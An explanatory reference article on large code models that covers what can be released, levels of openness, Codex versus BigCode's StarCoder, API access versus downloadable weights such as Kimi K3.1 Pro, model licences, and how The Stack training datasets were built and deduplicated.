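# Open Weights, Open Training Data and Closed Access in Large Code Models

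## What a code model consists of and which parts can be released

A code model is a large language model designed or widely used to write, repair and run software. It generates code from input such as the opening lines of a function or a description of a bug. GitHub Copilot, which made such models familiar to working programmers, began by suggesting code inside an editor. Newer products work as agents that edit files, run the result and try again when it fails. Most leading code models are now general-purpose models that also write prose and answer questions.

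Some developers of code models sell access and publish little else. Others publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. A few also publish the training data and training code. Writers call both weights-only releases and complete ones "open", but people can't tell from the weights alone what data and code were used to train the model.

### From source code to product

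The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose model into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. The early stages are easiest to follow in older code models, whose makers described them in some detail.

Building a code model starts with collecting code and deciding which files the model will train on. For Codex, its first large code model, OpenAI gathered 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share their work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI reduced this to 159 gigabytes by dropping files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters or digits. A group at Carnegie Mellon University removed a larger share of the data for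 its own model, PolyCoder. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (Xu, Alon and colleagues, 2022), the group started with 631 gigabytes in 12 programming languages and kept 254 after removing duplicates and very large or very short files.

The next step is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the corpus to a neural network in small pieces called tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. The resources required vary enormously. The largest PolyCoder model, with 2.7 billion weights, took eight graphics processors about six weeks. StarCoder, an open code model from 2023 with 15.5 billion weights, took about 320,000 processor-hours on a cluster of 512 more powerful processors, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). Bengio and colleagues estimate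 that pre-training a leading general-purpose system costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers make it usable through post-training, in which they show it worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) or reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check. A modest form of post-training, further training on correct, self-contained functions, raised Codex's first-try success on a set of test problems from 28.8% to 37.7%. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, so a developer who publishes only pre-training data now leaves out more of what makes a model capable than one who did so in 2022.

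Last, the developer wraps the model in a product, with filters, an interface and the software that lets an agent plan and use tools. Users of a closed model, one whose weights the developer withholds, interact only with this product. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) stresses in its definition of a closed model that the interface may hide several models and steps before and after them. For example, Chen and colleagues mention that a "distinct production version" of Codex powered Copilot, and Hughes and colleagues could not establish whether the model OpenAI sold as code-cushman-001 was the one in the Codex paper.

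### The releasable parts

Each stage leaves something behind that the developer can publish or keep.

| Part | Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Collection | The filtered source code and text, or a list precise enough to reassemble them |
| Data-processing code | Collection | The programs that filter the raw files and remove duplicates |
| Architecture and tokenizer | Design | The layout of the network, and the rules that cut text into tokens |
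| Training code | Pre-training and post-training | The programs and settings that produce the weights |
| Weights | Pre-training and post-training | The base model, the finished model, sometimes snapshots from along the way |
| Post-training data | Post-training | Worked examples, preference ratings, practice tasks with their automatic checks |
| Code to run the model | Product | The programs that load the weights and generate output |
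| Evaluation results and code | Testing | Scores, test problems and the scripts behind the scores |
| Documentation | All | Papers, model cards, descriptions of data and hardware |

Some of these parts are of little use without others. Weights cannot be used without the architecture, the tokenizer and code to run them, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* calls a model open-weight only if all of these are available.

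In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) sort the parts into weights, data and "pipeline", which covers nearly everything else. Their standard for data covers every stage of training, including the tasks for reinforcement learning, and how another model generated any of the data. They accept a list of pointers in place of the files if outsiders can largely rebuild the collection from it, but not a description that depends on an unpublished filtered subset. They find no consensus on what a developer must publish for the pipeline. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database of model releases, splits the parts further and lists the base model's data and weights separately from those of the version that users receive.

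PolyCoder's development suggests that even a good paper cannot replace training code. Xu and colleagues tried to follow OpenAI's choices when preparing PolyCoder's training data, but the Codex paper mentions "unique" files without explaining how OpenAI detected duplicates, and it mentions removing auto-generated files without defining them. Xu and colleagues did not include a step to remove auto-generated files.

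Apertus 1.5, a general-purpose model from the Swiss AI Initiative, is a current release that covers most of the table. Its developers publish the weights and the training and evaluation code, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) identifies every training dataset and the version used. Outsiders get third-party data from the original providers. Zingg and colleagues point out that even a release like this can be partly opaque, because developers often generate some of their training data with a language model that may not itself be fully transparent.

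### From closed to fully open

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of release in a table adapted from earlier work by Rishi Bommasani. An API, in the third row, lets a user's program send requests to a model on the provider's computers. The examples below are from Bengio and colleagues, except for OLMo, which Zingg and colleagues class as fully open.

| Level | What an outsider can do | Example |
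|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from any program | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to a specific need | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the model and run it | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Download everything, within limits that the licence sets | BLOOM (BigScience) |
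| Fully open | Download, change and share everything for any purpose | OLMo (Ai2) |

The table works as a rough scale, but the basis for the ranking changes partway down. The rows down to fine-tuning rank ways of accessing a model that stays on the developer's machines. The rows after that rank how many parts the developer releases, except that the last two differ only in their licence.

In the table, a model with secret training data and weights that anyone may use for any purpose ranks below BLOOM, whose developers published the data but restricted some uses. A company that wants to build a product would probably reverse that order, while a researcher who wants to search the training data for leaked test questions would keep it. Neither is wrong about which model is "more open", because they are judging different parts.

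Weights, data and pipeline can technically be released separately, which gives eight combinations before licences are considered. The OECD gives the example of a developer who releases the code that runs a model but keeps its weights closed. Zingg and colleagues suggest that for some purposes the best option may be a model with open weights and an open pipeline but closed data. In practice, most widely used models fall into three of the eight combinations: everything closed, only the weights open, or everything open. Commercial developers seldom publish every element because they want to keep a competitive edge, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey. Even specialists use the terms differently. The same survey calls BLOOM "fully open-source", which places it one row further down than Bengio and colleagues do.

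The term "open source" is hard to apply to models partly because it comes from software, where it clearly refers to source code. Programmers write source code for other people to read, and a computer can turn it into a working program cheaply and repeatably. A model has no such readable original. The closest equivalent is the training data plus the training code, but turning those into weights can be very expensive, and repeating the process for current frontier models does not produce the same weights.

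### Codex and the open counterpart

The choice of which parts to release became a practical matter for code models in 2021. In July, Chen and colleagues presented Codex, which solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems on the first try, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general text model at the time, solved none. In August, OpenAI (2021) offered Codex to businesses and developers through its API, at first free and by invitation. (The company has since reused the name for a coding agent.) OpenAI published the test problems, the scoring code and a paper about the training, but did not release the weights or the training data.

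Academic researchers could therefore do little more with Codex than send it requests and read the answers. Xu and colleagues complained that outsiders could not adapt the model to other tasks, study its internals or compress it into a model that needs less compute. They built PolyCoder in response. It predicted C code better than Codex did, but Codex did better in most other comparisons, and the group had the budget for less than half the usual number of training steps.

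BigCode, a better-funded project, grew out of a conversation in Utrecht between Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, a business-software company, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. They modelled it on BigScience, the open research collaboration behind BLOOM. According to Hughes and colleagues, the original technical goal was to train and release a 12-billion-parameter model that matched Codex. By the public announcement in September 2022, the planned size had grown to 15 billion parameters. In *BigCode*, ServiceNow put the dataset before the model and promised to include only files from repositories with permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions. The decision to publish the data thus restricted which code the dataset could contain, a restriction OpenAI did not face because it did not plan to distribute its corpus.

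In March 2023, while BigCode was still at work, OpenAI announced on a Monday that support for Codex would end that Thursday, which illustrated the point BigCode's founders had made. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers with Codex in their abstracts, which it described as an undercount, and warned that nobody would be able to reproduce the papers' results. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access, for a limited period.

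BigCode released StarCoder that May. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) report in *StarCoder* that the model matched or beat code-cushman-001, the version of Codex on OpenAI's API. StarCoder's licence forbids certain uses, such as generating malware, so it belongs in the row with BLOOM. Few developers of strong code models have followed BigCode in publishing their data. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that only two of the 50 best performers on the coding benchmark EvalPlus had open training data, and both were variants of StarCoder2, BigCode's later model.

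### What sets code apart

Much of the above applies to other language models too, but code differs as training data. A public repository often carries a licence that sets conditions for reuse, and its history records who wrote what. Authors can therefore look for their own work in a published dataset, and some object to finding it there. In *Open and responsible development of Large Language Models for code*, Li quotes replies from people who asked BigCode to remove their files. Some thought the project should have asked permission first, or paid. One worried about liability if someone traced faulty generated code back to its author.

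Code also allows a kind of marking that prose does not: run it and see. Each of the 164 Codex problems comes with unit tests, small programs that check whether a function returns the right results, and an answer counts as correct if it passes them all. Since a user can ask for several attempts, Chen and colleagues defined a score called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They generated n = 200 answers per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

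pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. The fraction is the probability that a random pick of k answers contains only failures. With 20 correct answers out of 200, a problem scores 0.10 for one attempt and about 0.66 for ten. For Codex, the score over all problems went from 28.8% with one attempt to 70.2% with a hundred.

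Anyone with API access can run such tests, so a closed code model is easier to check from outside than a closed model for, say, legal advice. But outsiders cannot rule out that the answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI wrote its problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing ones. Developers have since started using automatic checks in training too, by rewarding a model each time its program passes. A collection of tasks with good tests is now among the more useful things a developer of code models can publish or withhold.

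Security is another concern, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same work whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Bengio and colleagues describe both uses. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, reportedly helped stop a real attack in 2025. In the same period, AI companies found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in their operations. In 2021, Chen and colleagues judged that Codex, which failed most short exercises on its first try, did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware. They expected stronger successors to need more care, and for models on an API they proposed reviewing users, monitoring requests and limiting their rate, all of which require the developer to run the model.

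## What API access and downloadable weights each allow

Such safeguards work over an API because every request passes through computers that the provider controls. A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up that control, which accounts for most practical differences between the two kinds of access.

### Sending code out or bringing the model in

When a programmer uses a model over an API to fix a bug in a company's private software, the programmer's tool sends the provider a description of the bug, usually with the relevant source files. The provider's computers run the model and return an answer. The provider therefore receives a copy of the company's code, and whether it keeps that copy depends on its terms and on whether it follows them. An agent may send the provider much more, including the contents of hundreds of files and the output of every command it runs.

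The provider also writes the terms. Users of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's Kimi products agree to the *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), which were last updated on 28 July 2026 and took effect in their new version a week later.

A company that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own hardware without sending its code outside the company. When Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the newsletter Interconnected noted that anyone with enough computing power could run it "without interacting with its maker".

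API access and downloadable weights also differ in how much of the model's work a user can see. Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an API provider can return that text, shorten it or hide it. OpenAI showed users only a summary when it launched o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Moonshot's API does return a reasoning trace, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, saved one while testing K3's successor. Moonshot could stop returning traces at any time. Someone who runs the weights sees all the text the model generates, because their own software produces it. They can also record the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way to the next token, and alter them to see what changes. Commercial APIs normally don't return activations.

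Some providers let customers fine-tune a model over the API, but the result stays on the provider's machines, and the customer loses it if the provider closes the account or retires the underlying model. Users who download the weights can keep a retrained model on their own disks. They can also compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and reduces accuracy somewhat. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, released by outsiders on Hugging Face, demonstrates a new compression method on K3 and stores most of the weights at about 2.5 bits each.

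API customers also depend on the provider's later decisions, as Codex users found when OpenAI withdrew the model. A provider can also change a model without notice while keeping its name, which is a particular problem for research. Prices can change too. On 13 August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its peak price for V4-Pro output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a survey of how Chinese developers license their models. On the same day DeepSeek published new V4-Pro weights that anyone may host, so customers who disliked the price could look for another host, though perhaps not a cheaper one. In leaked notes from an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, doubted that third parties could match its costs. Huxiu points out that the price increase gave them more room to compete.

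The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after release. The Hugging Face user MIgion9 has already posted a copy of Moonshot's K3, *Kimi-K3*, which would still work if Moonshot deleted its own page. Hugging Face could remove public copies, but nobody could remove the ones on private disks. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw also can't make anyone install the corrected version. Before release, it therefore has to deal with whatever it wants to prevent. Moonshot tried to do this with K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking data before it published the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

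### Open weights on someone else's computers

Many people who use open-weight models never download them and instead send requests through the API of a company that has. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that forwards developers' API requests to many different models. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that open-weight models' share of the gateway's token traffic, all of which goes through APIs, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The share across the whole market could be quite different, because this is only one gateway and its customers have chosen a service that makes switching between models easy.

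These users don't get the full benefit of the weights. The host sees their requests and, like any other provider, can change its prices or drop the model. It may also have compressed the model to save money. But users do gain a choice of hosts. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, OpenRouter, another service that forwards requests, already listed seven providers for it. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. So competition had not yet lowered the price, but no single company could cut a user off from K3.

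### Kimi K3.1 Pro, from API to download

On 23 October 2026 Moonshot launched its next model, K3.1 Pro, in its apps, its programming tool Kimi Code and its API, and promised to release the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, most of it reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The API cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Moonshot also sold a version two to three times as fast for twice the price.

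K3.1 Pro was a closed model for its first twelve days, though Moonshot had promised to release the weights. Customers could send it requests, but they could not inspect it, move it to another host or keep it. Moonshot then put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November (5 November in China). It had similarly launched K3 on its own platform on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. Whatever the company's reasons, a gap like this makes it the only seller while interest is highest. It also leaves time to postpone the release if early users find something alarming.

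Once Moonshot released the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro, other companies could adapt the model to hardware that Moonshot does not run. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei announced support for two lines of its own AI systems. Organisations without NVIDIA chips can therefore run the model too.

### Who has enough memory

Permission to download a model is of little use without a machine that can hold it. To run at a reasonable speed, a model needs its weights in the fast memory attached to the graphics processors. The amount is easy to calculate:

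memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 31 GB | 15.5 GB | 7.8 GB |

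Real 4-bit model files are somewhat larger than 4 bits per parameter would imply. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and a 1.56-terabyte download, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Its 4-bit format stores an extra scaling factor for each small block of weights, and developers often keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision.

K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that part of it is made up of many sub-networks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. About 104 billion of its parameters are active at a time. This greatly reduces the computation per token but saves little memory, because the next token may need different experts and the machine has to keep them ready.

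The text that the model is processing also takes up memory. *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026) tested the 4-bit version of K3 on a single server with eight NVIDIA B300 processors, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or about 2.3 terabytes in total. The 4-bit weights fit with roughly 0.7 terabytes to spare, but 8-bit weights would not fit. Using vLLM, a free program for serving models, ten simultaneous requests of 64,000 tokens each took 100.5 seconds, and ten of 200,000 tokens took 295.2 seconds. Even on this machine, one setting made vLLM reserve more working memory than the server had, and it ran out of memory during the test.

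Running K3.1 Pro privately requires a large data-centre server, or the money to rent one. Cloud companies, many big firms and government agencies, and some universities can do this, but nearly all individuals cannot. A high-end consumer graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 44 of them just to hold the 4-bit weights, or 28 if the weights were compressed to 2.5 bits. 问舟's news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026) also warns that "downloadable" is far from "runs locally". Other large models pose the same problem. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn’t Enough* (2026) explains how to spread GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, across two linked workstations.

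Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from Alibaba, needs about a hundredth of the memory that K3.1 Pro does. At 4 bits it fits on one 24-gigabyte graphics card, with room left for the code it is working on. A single programmer can run it at home, disconnect from the internet and keep using it for as long as the hardware lasts. Only organisations can do the same with K3.1 Pro.

### What the licences forbid

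Anyone who can run a model still needs permission to use it, and the terms vary more than the word "open" suggests.

The MIT licence lets users do almost anything with a model, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text with any copy they pass on. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash are released under it. Qwen3.8-27B has the Apache 2.0 licence, which is nearly as permissive. Apache 2.0 adds an explicit patent licence, which users lose if they sue over patents in the licensed work, and it requires anyone who distributes modified files to mark them as changed. Neither licence restricts who can use the model or for what purpose, so a rival can host it and charge for it without paying the developer.

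Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition. A company must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 in any commercial product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. AboutCode, which catalogues software licences, lists this as a separate licence. Very few companies are big enough for the condition to matter, and those that are can comply by adding the name to their product's interface. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has used a licence that requires credit from anyone who distributes the model or a product that uses it, whatever their size.

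For K3, Moonshot kept the display clause and added a commercial one. The licence, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, defines "Model as a Service" as giving third parties fairly direct access to a language model, for example through an API. If a company or any affiliate runs such a business, and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose". Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists a separate licence for K3.1 Pro, named "kimi-k3.1-pro". A host should check that licence before relying on the K3 terms, because Moonshot has changed its conditions between models before.

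The K3 clause counts revenue from any source, including businesses unrelated to AI. According to Huxiu, this means a start-up that earns $19 million a year, all from selling access to models, owes Moonshot nothing, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement from its first day of hosting K3.

Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. Huxiu's figures suggest that smaller hosts fall below it. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. The two accounts can both be right if most hosting is a sideline of very large companies. Moonshot is now bargaining with those companies. DigitalOcean, an American cloud provider, has confirmed a commercial agreement. Huxiu cites Reuters reports that Moonshot has also held early talks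 with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wants as much as 30% of their revenue from K3 services.

The K3 licence exempts internal use, but the exemption is awkward for a code model. Use counts as internal only if it does not make the model, "its outputs, or its underlying capabilities" available to third parties, and a program that K3 wrote is an output. If a large cloud company's engineers write software with K3 and the company sells that software, the use is hard to call internal on a literal reading. Companies without a hosting business don't have to worry about the clause. Moonshot may never have meant it to cover this case, but a cautious lawyer would probably want Moonshot to confirm that in writing.

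Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max, its flagship, restricts more makers of programming tools than the K3 licence does. According to Huxiu, hosting businesses and makers of an "AI Work Assistant", a category that covers coding and office products, need a separate agreement once their group's revenue exceeds $50 million. A company with $100 million in annual revenue that sells a coding assistant and does no hosting could build it on K3 without asking Moonshot, because the K3 licence excludes finished products from its definition of hosting. To build the same assistant on Qwen3.8-Max, it would need an agreement with Alibaba, which sells a competing product called Qoder. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental model from August 2026, Alibaba dropped the revenue threshold, so even a small company in either business needs permission before commercial use.

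Huxiu compares these clauses to the licence changes that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have made since 2018, after cloud companies sold hosted versions of their open-source products without paying them.

Open and Responsible AI Licences (OpenRAIL) restrict what people do with a model, not how much money they make. StarCoder uses a version that BigCode adapted for code. Companies of any size may use StarCoder commercially for free, but an attached list forbids everyone from certain uses, including generating malware.

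The most restrictive licences allow only research or other non-commercial use. MiniMax's April 2026 licence for its M2.7 model, for example, is free for personal research, learning and local experiments, according to BestHub. Commercial use needs written permission in advance, and the licence defines commercial use so broadly that users argued over whether it covered writing code for work on their own machines. MiniMax relaxed the terms for M3 two months later. Products with up to $20 million in annual revenue now need only a credit and a single notice to the company. MiniMax counts only the product's revenue towards this limit, whereas Moonshot counts the whole group's revenue.

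### Who could enforce the terms

A licence is permission from the rights holder, so generally only they can sue over a breach. Moonshot, for example, could sue a host that ignored the K3 clause. Someone whose computer was infected by malware generated with StarCoder could not normally sue under StarCoder's licence, although other laws might help them.

A rights holder has to notice a breach before it can enforce a licence, and breaches of revenue clauses are much easier to notice than breaches of use restrictions. Cloud companies advertise the models they host and often publish their revenue, so Moonshot can find most offenders by reading price lists. These companies also have reputations to protect and legal departments. Ollama, a company whose software runs models locally, obtained a commercial licence from MiniMax before it offered M2.7 as a cloud service, according to BestHub. A criminal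 who runs StarCoder on a home computer doesn't advertise it, is probably breaking criminal law already, and is unlikely to stop because of a licence. OpenRAIL terms probably have most effect on respectable companies, which are the least likely to write malware.

It is also unsettled whether copyright covers the weights released under these licences, because copyright protects human creative work and weights come out of an automatic process. If it doesn't, a developer would have to rely on contract, which binds only those who accepted the terms. Someone who got the weights from a third party's copy could argue that they never accepted the terms. The K3 licence adds some uncertainty because it names no governing law and has no clause on when the permission ends.

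An API provider can close the account of a customer whose behaviour it objects to. Even if a developer of downloadable weights wins a court order or damages, the downloaded files stay where they are.

### Models built on other models

Much of the value of open weights lies in building on them, so it matters which terms carry over to the new model.

| Licence | Code model | What carries over to a model that someone retrains from the weights |
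|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The original notice; the builder can set other terms for the new work |
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B | The original notices and a record of changes; the builder can set other terms for the new work |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | The hosting and display clauses, which cover "derivative works" |
| MiniMax's credit terms | MiniMax models | A copy of the agreement, the credit, and a name that begins with "MiniMax" |
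| BigCode OpenRAIL-M | StarCoder | The list of forbidden uses, which the builder must include in the new licence |

If a small firm retrains K3 to write better Java and publishes the result under a new name, a large cloud company that wants to host it still needs an agreement with Moonshot, even if the cloud company has never downloaded anything from Moonshot. The small firm can't waive that condition because it received K3 under the same condition. If the original model had an MIT licence, the cloud company would only have to include the licence notice, unless the small firm added its own terms. Someone who merges two models with different licences has to satisfy both.

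Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on text that an older one generated, is a harder case because the new model contains none of the old weights. BigCode's licence explicitly counts distilled models as modifications, so the forbidden uses apply to them too. The MiniMax licence covers using its materials to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" another model, which may be broad enough to include distillation. The K3 licence does not define "derivative works", so a company that trained its own model on a million programs generated by K3 could reasonably argue that it owed Moonshot nothing.

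## How training code is collected, published and contested

A licence on a model's weights does not settle the rights in the code the model was trained on. Millions of programmers wrote that code, and each chose a licence or none. Only developers who publish their training sets have to explain in public how they treated those choices.

The Stack, BigCode's dataset, is the best-documented attempt to publish training code. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* calls The Stack and its successor the most influential resource for pre-training code models.

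### Building the first Stack

For the dataset described in *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) collected 220.9 million repository names from GHArchive, an independent project that records public events on GitHub. The names came from records for 2015 to early 2022. The team spent months downloading the repositories and obtained 137.4 million of them, as some had disappeared or become private. These held 51.8 billion files, but only about one in ten was unique, because programmers often copy each other's projects.

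Next the team looked for each repository's licence. GHArchive listed a licence for 26.4 million repositories. For the rest, a program searched for licence files and identified the likely licence in each. Over 80% of all repositories had no detectable licence. MIT covered 9.6% and Apache 2.0 covered 2.7%.

BigCode kept only files with permissive licences. It left out copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require derived works to carry the same terms, because copyleft advocates had argued that models trained on such code, and the models' outputs, break those terms. The team at first included three weaker copyleft licences by mistake and later removed them. A file also counted as permissive if any repository containing it had a permissive licence, so GPL code that someone had wrongly copied into an MIT-licensed project could end up in the dataset.

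The team then looked for near-duplicates, files that differ only in a few words. It measured the overlap between two files with Jaccard similarity,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of distinct words found in both files divided by the number found in either. If two files have 100 distinct words each and share 95, J is 95/105, or about 0.90. BigCode treated anything above 0.85 as a duplicate.

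Comparing every pair among 317 million files would take about 5 × 10^16 comparisons, so the team used MinHash, which reduces each file to 256 numbers. Each number is the smallest value that a particular hash function gives for any word in the file. The probability that a given number matches between two files equals their Jaccard similarity, J, so the share of matching numbers estimates J. An index then groups files with similar numbers, and only files in the same group need to be compared. This step removed 38.6% of the permissive files and 53.7% of their volume.

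For the 30 languages in the first release, the licence filter cut 29.6 terabytes of code to 3.1, and near-deduplication cut that to 1.45. Kocetkov and colleagues tested the effects of both steps by training small, 350-million-parameter models on different Python subsets. Removing near-duplicates improved performance in every experiment. Models trained only on permissively licensed code matched published results for Codex and CodeGen, but models trained on code under all licences did much better. Respecting licences therefore reduced performance, at least at this scale, and a developer that keeps its training data secret can ignore them without anyone noticing.

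According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, version 1.1 increased the number of accepted licences from 18 to 193 and the number of programming languages from 30 to 358. That version was 6.4 terabytes. BigCode trained StarCoder on version 1.2.

### The Stack v2 and StarCoder2

BigCode built the second version of The Stack from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that collects and preserves source code, instead of crawling GitHub again. It took the archive's September 2023 snapshot and kept the latest state of each GitHub repository's main branch (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*).

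BigCode also detected licences file by file. It used the repository's licence from GitHub's records where there was one, but about 97% of repositories had none recorded. For those, a tool called ScanCode searched for licence texts and applied each one to the files in and below the directory where it found it. If ScanCode found several licences for a file, all had to be permissive. If it found none, the file counted as unlicensed, and BigCode kept it, although the first version of the dataset had left such files out.

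Much of BigCode's remaining work was cleaning the data. Fifteen volunteers inspected samples of about 1,000 file types and rejected 130 of the types. Automatic filters much like those used for Codex removed machine-generated files, files with few letters and files over 100,000 lines. A virus scanner removed 59,442 files out of 654 million. A model called StarPII replaced names, email addresses, passwords and access keys with placeholders. BigCode also removed files containing questions or answers from several common benchmarks.

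Besides source files, StarCoder2's training set included bug discussions, notebooks, documentation, 3,541 free programming books and questions from the site Stack Overflow. The team also kept 3.3 million of about 300 million pull requests, in which programmers propose changes to a project and others review them.

| StarCoder2 model | Programming languages in the main code set | Unique tokens | Tokens seen in base training |
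|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 17 | 622 billion | 3.1 trillion |
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 659 billion | 3.5 trillion |
| 15 billion parameters | 619 | 913 billion | 4.1 trillion |

Each model was trained on its data for about four and a half to five passes, then on another 200 billion tokens so it could handle longer inputs. The largest model matched or beat CodeLlama-34B, a Meta model more than twice its size whose training data Meta had not released.

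In 2026 Hugging Face published a third version without the BigCode name. The company crawled GitHub directly up to August 2025 and collected 224 million repositories. While building the new version, the team found that a bug had made version 2 discard more files as duplicates than intended, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

| | The Stack v1 | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
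| Code dates from | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Languages | 30, later 358 | 619 | 713 in the training set |
| Full size | 3.1 TB, later 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Code tokens for training | About 200 billion | 775 billion | About 4.9 trillion |
| Files without a licence | Left out | Included | Included |
| What a user downloads | The files | Identifiers | The files |

Published figures for these datasets vary slightly. Lozhkov and colleagues report that the first version has 384 languages. Hugging Face lists about 550 billion training tokens for the second version, which is closer to the count for the 17-language subset.

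### Naming a file without handing it over

For version 2, BigCode published a list of Software Heritage identifiers. A file's identifier consists of a short prefix and 40 hexadecimal characters, which a hash function computes from the file's contents. Identical files get the same identifier wherever they are, and changing one character in a file changes its identifier. Nobody can reconstruct the code from its identifier. Software Heritage links the identifiers of files to those of directories and commits (saved states of a project), so a list can also record which files belonged together.

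Publishing a list of file identifiers allowed BigCode to disclose exactly what it had trained on without distributing the files. Anyone with a copy of a file can compute its identifier and check whether it is on the list. Training on the data requires obtaining the listed files separately.

Anyone who wants StarCoder2's source-code training files must first fetch each one from Software Heritage's storage on Amazon's servers. A Hugging Face user, Chinglin, asked whether there was a way to do this in bulk, and another user answered with a script that downloads the files one at a time. The training set for the largest StarCoder2 model has 528 million files in 32 popular languages alone, and downloading them at 1,000 files a second would take about six days. The archive holds the original files, including the passwords and email addresses that BigCode had masked, so the user must mask them again.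 The list of source files also omits the other 138 billion tokens, which come from pull requests, documentation and other sources.

A list like this also depends on the archive. If Software Heritage deletes a file at its author's request, the identifier stays on the list but no longer retrieves the file. Code authors may well consider that an advantage, but it means two researchers who rebuild the dataset a year apart could get different data.

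Version 3 includes the files again, which makes it much easier to use and means that Hugging Face itself distributes the code. According to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* page, personal data in the full version has not been masked, and that version may contain credentials and access keys.

### Looking up and withdrawing code

"Am I in The Stack" is a web page where programmers can enter a GitHub username and see which of that user's repositories are in the dataset. The page links to a GitHub form for requesting removal, which Hughes and colleagues say takes two clicks for someone already logged in. The request must come from the account that owns the repositories, so that BigCode can check it automatically. Owners can withdraw all their repositories or only some, and BigCode's *The Stack* says they can also ask to have commits and bug discussions removed. BigCode then leaves the material out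 of the next version.

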